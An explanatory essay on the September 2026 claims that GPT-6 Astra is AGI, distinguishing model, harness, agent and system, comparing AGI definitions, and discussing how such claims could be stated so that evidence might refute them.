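# Is general intelligence a property of whole AI systems, and can such a claim be tested?

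## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can, rather than a single task such as chess or translation. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition or a test. They also disagree about what kind of thing could have general intelligence. On one view, it lies in the trained neural network, or is a set of abilities that testers can measure one at a time. On another, it belongs to the whole working system of network, memory, tools and software, and may be absent from every part. In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived, but it is not obvious which of these views they held.

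### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived. Congratulations @OpenAI team." PYMNTS quoted the post in *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer* and noted that OpenAI had trained the model on Nvidia's chips, so Huang was not a neutral observer.

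Brockman's position is more hedged than the headlines. At the briefing he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but said of its arrival that "it might be about this model" and left users to judge for themselves. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he calls AGI "almost this blurry thing" and recalls that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. He suggests that "most people's AGI threshold" may have been crossed with the previous model or with Astra, or may be crossed with the next one. That is partly a forecast about what people will agree to call AGI, which is separate from what a machine can do.

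In the interview, Brockman came close to giving a criterion. Asked whether AGI requires a network that keeps learning after training, he said it is a detail whether memory sits in the network itself or in a scratchpad of written notes. What matters, in his view, is whether "you have a system" that can learn from its user and adapt to that user's needs. The candidate for AGI was therefore a model at the briefing and a system in the interview. Huang's usage has shifted similarly. According to TechSpot (2026), his September post was his second such declaration of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

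On 10 September, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". The interview supports this finding, since it gives learning and adapting as the criterion but doesn't say how much of either is enough. The Society then compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, which neither executive had done. These tests range from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, to a list of ten varied tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra has results in reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, but nobody has run it on several of the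 other proposed tests, and for the imitation game the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of related models. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The result is much weaker evidence about Astra than about what OpenAI can build.

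The body of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes no claim to AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI also left out a score on GDPval, its own measure of economically valuable work, even though its charter defines AGI in terms of such work.

### Model, harness, agent and AI system

Booking a tennis court, one of the errands in OpenAI's launch video, illustrates four terms that public discussion tends to confuse. The *model* is the trained neural network alone, with its weights (the numbers that training has set) held fixed. Given a picture of a booking page and a request for Saturday morning, the model can produce the instruction to click on the ten o'clock slot, but it can't carry out the click, because a model only produces output. The *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around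 the model. It takes the screenshot, passes it to the model, carries out the click, stores a note that the user dislikes early starts, and stops before any payment. An *agent* is a model in a harness that acts in repeated steps towards a goal, in this case booking the court. The *AI system* is everything that produces the result: this agent, perhaps a second one that checks the calendar, the browser, the stored notes, and the user who steps in to approve the charge.

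Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, supply a compact notation for the first three. Without their time subscripts, an agent is a pair,

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, another word for its weights, and Σ (sigma) for the harness. The harness in turn has four parts,

Σ = (p, m, T, g)

which are the prompts or standing instructions (p), the memory together with the rules for writing to it and reading from it (m), the tools (T), and the control logic, such as scheduling and safety limits (g). Let X be whatever the agent has before it at a given moment, say the current screenshot and the plan so far. The chance that it takes some action a is then

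π(a | X; θ, Σ)

and this depends on θ and Σ jointly. Two agents with the same model can behave differently, and so can two agents with the same harness.

The harness can have a large effect on performance. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. How much a harness contributes also depends on the model inside it, because a prompt that helps one model can hinder the next. Brockman told Stratechery that written guides OpenAI had painstakingly built up over the year, to show its models the right way of doing things, now make Astra perform worse.

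In these terms, the *component-level account* holds that general intelligence is a property of θ, or of a set of separable abilities. The *system-level account* holds that it is a property of the organised whole. The whole may include more than the pair (θ, Σ), because an AI system can contain several agents and a human helper, for whom the notation has no symbol.

Product names obscure these distinctions. OpenAI describes Astra running in its own Codex harness, in Cognition's coding agent Devin, and in a third harness for the ARC-AGI-3 run. It adds that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users see, because the instructions and available tools differ. The sentence "Astra is AGI" therefore specifies θ but not Σ.

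### The definitions in use

Definitions of AGI predate current AI technology. In 1997, Mark Gubrud, writing about international security, defined it as machines usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His definition is quoted in *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Four later definitions matter most here. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in general, for both machines and animals. OpenAI included a definition of AGI in its 2018 charter. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI by how efficiently a machine learns new skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a list of cognitive abilities.

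| Source | What it asks for | Standard of comparison | System or abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Human workers | A system, judged by the work it does |
| ARC Prize | Learning new skills as efficiently as a person | Human learners | One ability, shown by a system |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mind | A well-educated adult | Abilities |
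| Legg and Hutter | Success at reaching goals across many environments | None; a matter of degree | A whole agent, judged by results |

A system can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Suppose a company connected an average model to excellent databases, calculators and checking software, and the resulting system outperformed people at most paid work. It would meet the charter's definition, but it might still fall short of a well-educated adult's abilities if testers took the tools away, and it might learn new skills slowly.

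Experts looking at the same machines have therefore reached opposite verdicts. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (networks trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with those early models, because mastery of language opened up an indefinite range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, thinks that today's machines do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less reading. Bach's standard is close to the ARC Prize's, while Agüera y Arcas's requires breadth but not much skill, so the two could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether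 a system is AGI.

The charter's wording has drawn particular criticism. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore start or stop meeting the charter's definition because the labour market changed, even if the system itself did not. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson asked in response which humans, smarter at what, and with what tools, memory or other scaffolding. Her question about scaffolding is the question of Σ again.

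### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different systems can be tested in the same way. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a machine that scores 70% is below, at or above human level. An *open-ended task* has no fixed list of acceptable answers and no agreed automatic check. Planning a friend's birthday is open-ended, for example, but booking a court is not, because the booking either exists or doesn't.

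A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. Whether a claim about AGI is falsifiable depends almost entirely on how AGI is defined. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If AGI means matching every human cognitive ability, one confirmed case of that kind refutes the claim. If it means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, the same case does not refute it, because people aren't paid to do such trivial things. If the speaker has given no definition, they can switch from the first meaning to the second whenever a counterexample turns up. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the underlying fault underspecification and list irrefutability among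 its effects. They recommend replacing AGI as the field's guiding goal with several specific goals, but one can reject that recommendation and still accept the diagnosis.

### What has depended on the word

For some years, the definition of AGI had large financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces this history from 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Under the agreement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI existed. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a dispute between the two companies, and they looked for a firmer one. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that they had defined AGI, in an undisclosed agreement, as systems able to generate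 the maximum profits OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

The profit test was easier to check than any definition in the table above, but it measured profit rather than intelligence, so a narrow product with enough customers might pass it and a brilliant system given away free would fail. The panel was harder to check, because it left the judgement to people with no public standard for making it.

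The clause has since been dropped. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that gives it a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and continues OpenAI's payments through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred the end of the clause from the quoted phrase, and The Decoder reported it outright. Brockman confirmed it at the Astra briefing, in remarks reported by the technology site The New Stack and quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the amendment, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's exclusive rights at stake, but by September Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without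 contractual consequences.

Safety decisions need a more definite criterion than AGI. METR discusses biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control as risks of AGI, but notes that systems short of AGI could pose lesser forms of these risks. OpenAI used a much narrower category when it decided how to release Astra. Its safety policy sets a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which Axios explains as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI judged that Astra met this threshold and withheld its most advanced cyber capabilities from ordinary customers. The threshold specifies a task, a level of difficulty and a limit on human help, and an evaluator can set about testing for each.

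A law that attached duties to AGI would need the same detail and would also have to say who bears the duties. If general intelligence is a property of the model, they fall on the company that trained it. If it is a property of the system, a customer who buys an ordinary model and builds a good enough harness might create an AGI that the model's maker never had. Something similar has happened on one benchmark. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 by itself, and that Nvidia reached 100% with the same model by adding memory and tools.

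## Stating the claim so that evidence could count against it

Claude Opus 5's low score on ARC-AGI-3 without Nvidia's additions counts against the claim that the model alone could solve the puzzles, but not against the weaker claim that it could solve them in a suitable harness. If Nvidia's engineers had failed too, someone defending the weaker claim could have replied that nobody had built the right harness yet. Whether evidence can refute a claim to general intelligence depends on how the claim is worded, and especially on how it combines "all" and "some".

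### "All", "some" and mixtures of the two

The simplest claim to test is "This system matches people on every task in list T". Once testers have fixed T and the scoring, a single task on which the system falls short refutes the claim. If T is finite, they can also prove the claim by showing that the system matches people on every task. If T means every task that people can do, testers can never finish the list, so they can refute the claim but not prove it.

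Popper (1959) explained this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. One white raven would refute "All ravens are black", but no observation could refute "There are white ravens", because nobody can search the whole world to confirm that there are none. Popper concluded that a bare statement of existence is not part of empirical science until a theory specifies more about the thing and how to find it. For example, chemists looked in vain for the element with atomic number 72 until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory.

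Now consider "Some harness exists with which this model matches people on every task". In the notation of the previous section, with ∃ for "there is some" and ∀ for "for every", the claim is

∃Σ ∀t: (θ, Σ) matches people on task t

No observation will settle the claim either way. When a system fails a task, the failure rules out only the harness it used, and engineers can always write another. Success on a task still leaves an unlimited number untested.

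Reversing the order of the symbols gives the weaker claim that for each task there is some harness that works (∀t ∃Σ). This claim could be true even if engineers had to build a new harness for every task, in which case much of the intelligence may be theirs. OpenAI's published results for Astra came from at least three harnesses, so even perfect results would support only the weaker claim.

In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called statements of the ∀∃ kind "all-and-some" statements, such as "Every substance is soluble in some solvent". Dissolving gold confirms this statement, but failing to dissolve another substance does not refute it, since someone may later find a solvent that works. The denial, that some substance is insoluble in every solvent, is equally undecidable, and the harness claim has the same form as that denial.

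| Form | Everyday example | Claim about AI | Can observation refute it? | Can observation establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Some", within limits | There is a mermaid in this pond | One of these five harnesses gets the model through list T | Yes | Yes |
| "All" | All ravens are black | This system matches people on every task they can do | Yes | No |
| "Some", without limits | There are white ravens | Some harness gets the model through list T | No | Yes |
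| Both, without limits | Every substance has a solvent | Some harness lets the model match people on every task | No | No |

Watkins thought some such statements could be made testable. "Everybody has a mother" is also an all-and-some statement, but it becomes testable once we add that an umbilical cord joined mother and child, because we then know where to look. With "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere", we don't know where to look. A time limit can also make a claim testable. We can never disprove the claim that a cure for a disease exists, but we can disprove the claim that three years of hard research will find one. The harness claim needs to be restated in the same way, as the claim that a named team will, within six months and on a stated budget, build a harness with which this model matches people on list T.

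Even the claim that a system fails at a task has to specify a number of attempts and a required success rate. Watkins pointed out that a lump of sugar failing to dissolve in one glass of water does not show that sugar is insoluble in water. Similarly, one failed attempt does not show that an agent can't do a task, because its actions are probabilistic.

The unlimited claims are still meaningful. Watkins thought that they can guide research because they rule out certain hypotheses, such as "gold is insoluble", and that a researcher's pig-headedness is sometimes more fruitful than sober acceptance of failure. An engineer convinced that a better harness always exists may well find one, but that conviction is not an empirical finding about the model.

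### Denials of AGI have the same defect

No finite amount of testing can refute the claim "No AI system is generally intelligent", although it looks like a universal statement that one counterexample would refute. It means that for every AI system there is some task that people can do and the system can't, which makes it an all-and-some statement. A critic who finds such a task for the latest system has confirmed one instance, and a critic who can't find one may still find it later. To refute the claim, somebody would have to show that a system succeeds at every task people can do. As with the harness claim, the remedy is to add a limit. For example, "no system released before 2028 will match people on more than 80% of list T" could turn out to be false.

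In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping denial, using the mathematics of learning to argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI. A trained model performs well on new cases if they come from the same distribution as its training data, meaning that the same situations occur with the same frequencies. Human behaviour and its surroundings, they say, are *non-ergodic*, meaning that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many possible histories. Their example is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal chances. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps going typically loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. If life is like this, past data never properly represent what comes next, and a model fitted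 to them has no guarantee of performing well on new cases.

The argument does not establish its conclusion, because a system can succeed without a guarantee of success, and people also learn from a past that differs from their future. Landgrebe and Smith answer that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being. But a machine might match people at their tasks without modelling them, much as a calculator does arithmetic without modelling an accountant.

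Landgrebe and Smith describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that it concerns what is possible and covers every machine, and they accept that flaws in particular benchmarks do not prove it. They do make one prediction that could fail, which is that machines will do badly on tests built from non-ergodic data that developers keep out of training and continually renew, because machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. Two results already count against this prediction if it is read literally. No training set contained the proof that OpenAI's unreleased model found for the Navier–Stokes problem, and Astra reached 99.9% in one harness on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that proofs and puzzles follow explicit rules and so are not the kind of data they mean. They would then need to say how to identify the right kind of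 data before the results come in, and to set a score and a date.

### Blaming the prompt, the harness or the grader

Suppose that someone has stated a claim properly and the system then fails a task on the list. The defender can still say that the prompt was ambiguous, that the harness crashed or that the grader was wrong. This is an old problem in the philosophy of science, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. No hypothesis predicts anything by itself. If C is the claim, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the assumptions that the prompt, harness and grader were sound, then the prediction has the form

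(C and A₁ and A₂ and A₃) → success

and a failure shows only that at least one of the four is false. In a passage that Watkins quotes, Duhem wrote of such an experiment that "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Popper accepted the logic, and added that scientists can sometimes pin the blame on a newly introduced hypothesis if the rest of the system has already stood up to testing.

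Models sometimes fail a benchmark problem because the grading is wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working solutions. The auditors also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a strong sign that the answers had been in their training data. This gives critics a reason to discount successes. Defenders and critics can therefore both dismiss results they don't like, and both will sometimes be right to do so.

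Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, proposed a test that philosophers still use to tell a fair repair of a theory from an excuse. Scientists working on a research programme protect a core of ideas by adjusting the assumptions around it. The adjustments are *progressive* if they predict something new and at least some of the predictions come true, and *degenerating* if they only accommodate results already known. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) calls this a textbook case of progress. Observers could use the supposition to decide where to point their telescopes, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

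The same test works when an AI system fails a task. If the defender blames an ambiguous prompt, people should also have trouble with the original wording, and the system should succeed on new tasks that are worded unambiguously. Testers can check both predictions. If the defender merely rewords the prompt until the system passes this one task, nothing follows about any other task.

### Shifting definitions

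People can also rescue a claim about AGI by changing what the term means. The independent researcher Longmire, in a 2026 post that the forum LessWrong rejected for relying on AI in the writing, argues that the term's history is degenerating in Lakatos's sense, because each new definition accommodated an embarrassing result but produced no predictions. In Longmire's account, AGI first meant human-level ability across the board, measured by the Turing test. When chatbots passed informal versions of that test but reasoned badly, researchers turned to graded levels of capability, then to economically valuable work, and finally to definitions loose enough for existing systems to meet.

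Longmire dates OpenAI's economic definition to 2024, but it was in the charter in 2018, before the failures it supposedly accommodates, and in 1997 Gubrud was already defining AGI by the work it could do. The definitions also come from people who never shared a theory, so it is unclear whose programme is degenerating. The criticism still applies to any individual who lowers the bar after a disappointment and, as Longmire acknowledges, equally to a sceptic who raises it after a success. Few participants in this debate name a result that would count for the other side, but Longmire did: agents that work stably over long periods on genuinely novel tasks. The post put the chance of a real surprise from agents within two years at 20–25%. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 goes some way towards such a surprise, though solving puzzles is not the same as sustained independent work.

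A simpler reply to Longmire is that AGI is a descriptor, not a theory, so asking whether it is falsifiable makes no more sense than asking whether the word "planet" is. Statements that use the word can be false, such as "somebody will have publicly verified an AGI by 2030" or "a machine built to this design will be an AGI", and several dated predictions of the first sort have already failed. This reply is correct about the word, and it removes the demand that every use of it come with a test. But a dated prediction also needs an agreed means of verification, because without one, two people can wait until 2030 and then disagree about whether the event has happened. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) is stricter and treats claims of AGI as undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies the distribution of tasks and the resources allowed.

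### Evidence that accumulates

Some researchers reject the demand for a decisive test. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, conclude that current large language models are generally intelligent. They start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and drop requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfection or mastery of every field. They say there is no sharp threshold, though people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't. They also argue that we judge other people by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads. They write that "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

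Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes how the four researchers sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. Another group at the university found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert achievement, such as olympiad gold medals, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever make. The four researchers hold that the best models have reached the lower two tiers.

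It is reasonable to let evidence accumulate, since doctors and juries do the same. But the method carries an obligation that is easy to miss. Let G be the hypothesis that a system is generally intelligent. A pass on some test multiplies the odds in favour of G by

P(pass | G) / P(pass | not G)

that is, by how much likelier a pass is if G is true than if it is false. Now suppose that a failure on the same test would not have lowered the odds at all. Then failure is equally likely whether or not G is true, and since the chances of passing and failing add up to one, so is a pass. The ratio is 1 and the pass is no evidence. Anyone who counts a success in favour of AGI must therefore be willing to count the corresponding failure against it, at least a little.

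The comment doesn't always meet this obligation. It answers the objection that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people have false memories too. That shows that some error is compatible with general intelligence, but if no rate of error would count against a model, a low rate can't count in its favour. In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noticed that the comment starts from the tasks that humans can do but later dismisses tasks that need a body as an anthropocentric demand. A fixed list of tasks would settle from the start whether those are included.

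Chen and colleagues are right, however, to object when sceptics revise their hypotheses after each success by AI, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply published as a letter to *Nature*, is open to this objection. Vannacci argues that text prediction, the known mechanism of a language model, already explains what the model does, so AGI would require behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully account for. But everything a machine does comes from its mechanism, so no behaviour could meet this standard. By the same reasoning, people would stop counting as intelligent once neuroscientists had finished explaining the brain.

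Marcus gives a more substantial reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They say that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that the comment replaces this with high scores on tests that developers can train towards. They add that different processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, pigeons learned to sort photographs by whether they contained people, including photographs they had never seen, and nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly.

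The most interesting evidence from Marcus and colleagues concerns the reliability of news sources. Language models often gave the same final ratings as human evaluators, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts. The researchers take this as a sign that behaviour can't settle the matter. But confidence on thin evidence is also behaviour, and a test that scored it would have detected the difference, so the example is better read as an argument for more searching tests. They also discounted AI proofs of some open mathematical problems because such problems may have stayed open through obscurity. That argument is now dated, since it can't apply to a problem as well known as Navier–Stokes.

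At Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin made the most radical version of the point about processes. He argued that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could in principle pass any typed test without being at all intelligent. This is hard to deny as a point about the concept of intelligence, but it matters less for testing actual machines, since such a table would not fit in the visible universe. Maudlin replies that language models show how compact an unintelligent system with good outputs can be, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

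At the opposite extreme, Pesce (2026), in *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, argues that AI tests are breaking down for the same reasons that tests of human intelligence always have, and that this breakdown proves that AGI is here. If both good scores and the breakdown of the tests support the claim, it is hard to see what result could count against it. Happiness and literary merit are also hard to measure, but difficulty in testing a machine for them would not show that it had either.

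### Committing in advance

Gary Marcus has also tried the opposite approach of writing down the tasks before anyone knows the result. The ten tasks that the AGI Society consulted come from his December 2024 bet with Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

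Unlike most claims about AGI, the bet has a deadline and a threshold, so one side has to lose. But judges may disagree about what counts as "Pulitzer-calibre". For the result to bear on generality, one system should also have to do all eight tasks, since otherwise eight specialised systems could succeed at one each. The exact wording of a task matters too. Astra formalised one very hard proof in its work on Navier–Stokes, but the task asks for arbitrary proofs to be formalised.

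A published list also gives developers something to train for. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), computer scientist and entrepreneur Andrew Ng proposes a test that avoids this by keeping the tasks secret. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human would.

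Ng's test comes closer than any fixed list of tasks to measuring what an employer would want to know, and it requires learning on the job. But a machine that passes by working in a call centre has shown only that it can do that job. The judge may choose any job, so the underlying claim is again about all tasks, and each trial samples only one. The machine will pass if a lenient judge picks easy work and fail if a hostile judge looks for a weakness. To fix how the tasks are drawn, the parties can agree beforehand on the number of judges, the range of jobs they draw from, and a rule that nobody may alter the system after the draw.

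### OpenAI's definition as a testable claim

The charter's standard, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, leaves open which humans, tasks and tools are meant, the kind of question Rebecca Johnson asked. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that such unstated choices largely determine the verdict. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones could not reach a verdict under economic definitions because there was no adequate evidence of machines replacing human labour. The following version states its choices explicitly, though the details are only illustrative.

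> GPT-6 Astra, running in the Codex harness, outperforms experienced workers at most computer-based work in the United States, weighted by wages. Both the model and the harness are frozen on 1 March 2027, and the system gets no human help after the initial brief. After the freeze, an independent body draws 400 tasks from each of 20 groups of occupations. Workers with at least five years' experience do the same tasks with the same software and time limits, but without AI. Three graders from the occupation compare each pair of results without knowing which is the system's. The system wins a comparison if at least two graders prefer its work, and it outperforms workers in a group if it wins at least 55% of that group's comparisons. For the claim to hold, the groups where it outperforms workers must account for more than half of all wages in the 20 groups, based on results published by 30 September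 2027.

The claim covers only computer-based work, so it is narrower than the charter, which also covers nursing and plumbing. The ban on AI for the human workers matters because a lawyer who uses Astra is much harder to beat than one who doesn't. How much evidence a 55% win rate provides depends on the number of tasks. If graders had no real preference, the share of wins in 50 comparisons would still typically differ from 50% by about seven percentage points, since √(0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.07. With 400 comparisons, it would typically differ by about 2.5 points, so a 55% win rate in any one group is unlikely to be luck.

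The final step is a weighted sum. If wᵢ is group i's share of wages and pᵢ is the share of comparisons the system wins in that group, the claim is true when the wᵢ of all groups with pᵢ ≥ 0.55 add up to more than 0.5. The following example uses invented figures for a smaller version with five groups.

| Group | System preferred | Share of wages | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
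| Clerical | 60% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sales | 50% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Law | 58% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Design | 40% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The system clears the margin in software, clerical work and law. Their combined weight is 0.70 by wages, which makes the claim true, but 0.45 by number of workers, so a claim that used those weights would be false on the same results. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" does not specify which weights to use. Even with wage weights, a fall in the clerical score from 60% to 52% would lower the total to 0.45 and refute the claim.

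OpenAI could still blame a failure on the graders or the harness, so the parties should also agree before the test on which repairs are allowed. They might slip in pairs of results of known quality to check the graders, and allow one rerun for each task on which the software crashed. Any other change would produce a new system, which would have to be tested on new tasks. Someone other than OpenAI should draw the tasks. As Aguilera Briones argues, a criterion is less fit to serve as a public standard when its author profits from the verdict, though that doesn't make it false.

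## Deciding whether the claim is about a component or the whole system

If Astra passed the test just described, the success would belong to the model and the Codex harness together. On a component-level account, Astra had its general ability before it used the harness and could use that ability elsewhere. On a system-level account, the ability may exist only in the combination, in which case it makes no sense to ask how much of it the model had beforehand.

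The question of what has the intelligence (a network, an agent, or a larger arrangement of agents and people) is easy to confuse with the question of whether intelligence is a single capacity or a collection of abilities. Answering one doesn't answer the other, because a tester can divide intelligence into abilities and still measure each of them in the whole system.

### Ten abilities, scored one at a time

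*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed component-level account. Hendrycks and colleagues start from people, the only existing example of general intelligence, and borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of research into which mental test scores rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and divides those into narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities for machines, make each worth 10% of a total score, and define an AGI as a system that scores 100%.

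| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
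| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

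Each 10% is divided further. The 10% for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, is split into 4% for induction, 2% each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1% each for planning and for adapting to feedback. Graders test each skill with the best tests available at the time rather than a fixed set of questions. They award the points by hand, so two careful graders may reach different totals.

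In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out since. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues call the profile "jagged". They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power. If that is right, the lowest score would be a better summary than the total, and GPT-5's lowest was zero. They concede much of this, noting that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

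This account is component-level because of how it treats workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model that can't store new memories can reread a very long record of earlier work each time it acts, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool. In their view, this hides the weakness without fixing it and gives a brittle illusion of generality. Brockman disagrees, calling it a detail whether memory sits in the network or in a scratchpad of notes. The same model's total score can differ by up to ten points depending on which view is right.

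Part of this disagreement can be tested. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that long records will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If an agent with stored notes handled a month of such work as well as a person, it would be hard to keep calling its memory an illusion. If it repeatedly lost track in the third week, Brockman's detail would matter a great deal.

Google DeepMind has proposed a similar list of abilities but would measure them in a different thing, the AI system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks to a system and to a representative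 sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the resulting profiles with imaginary systems and have not scored any real ones.

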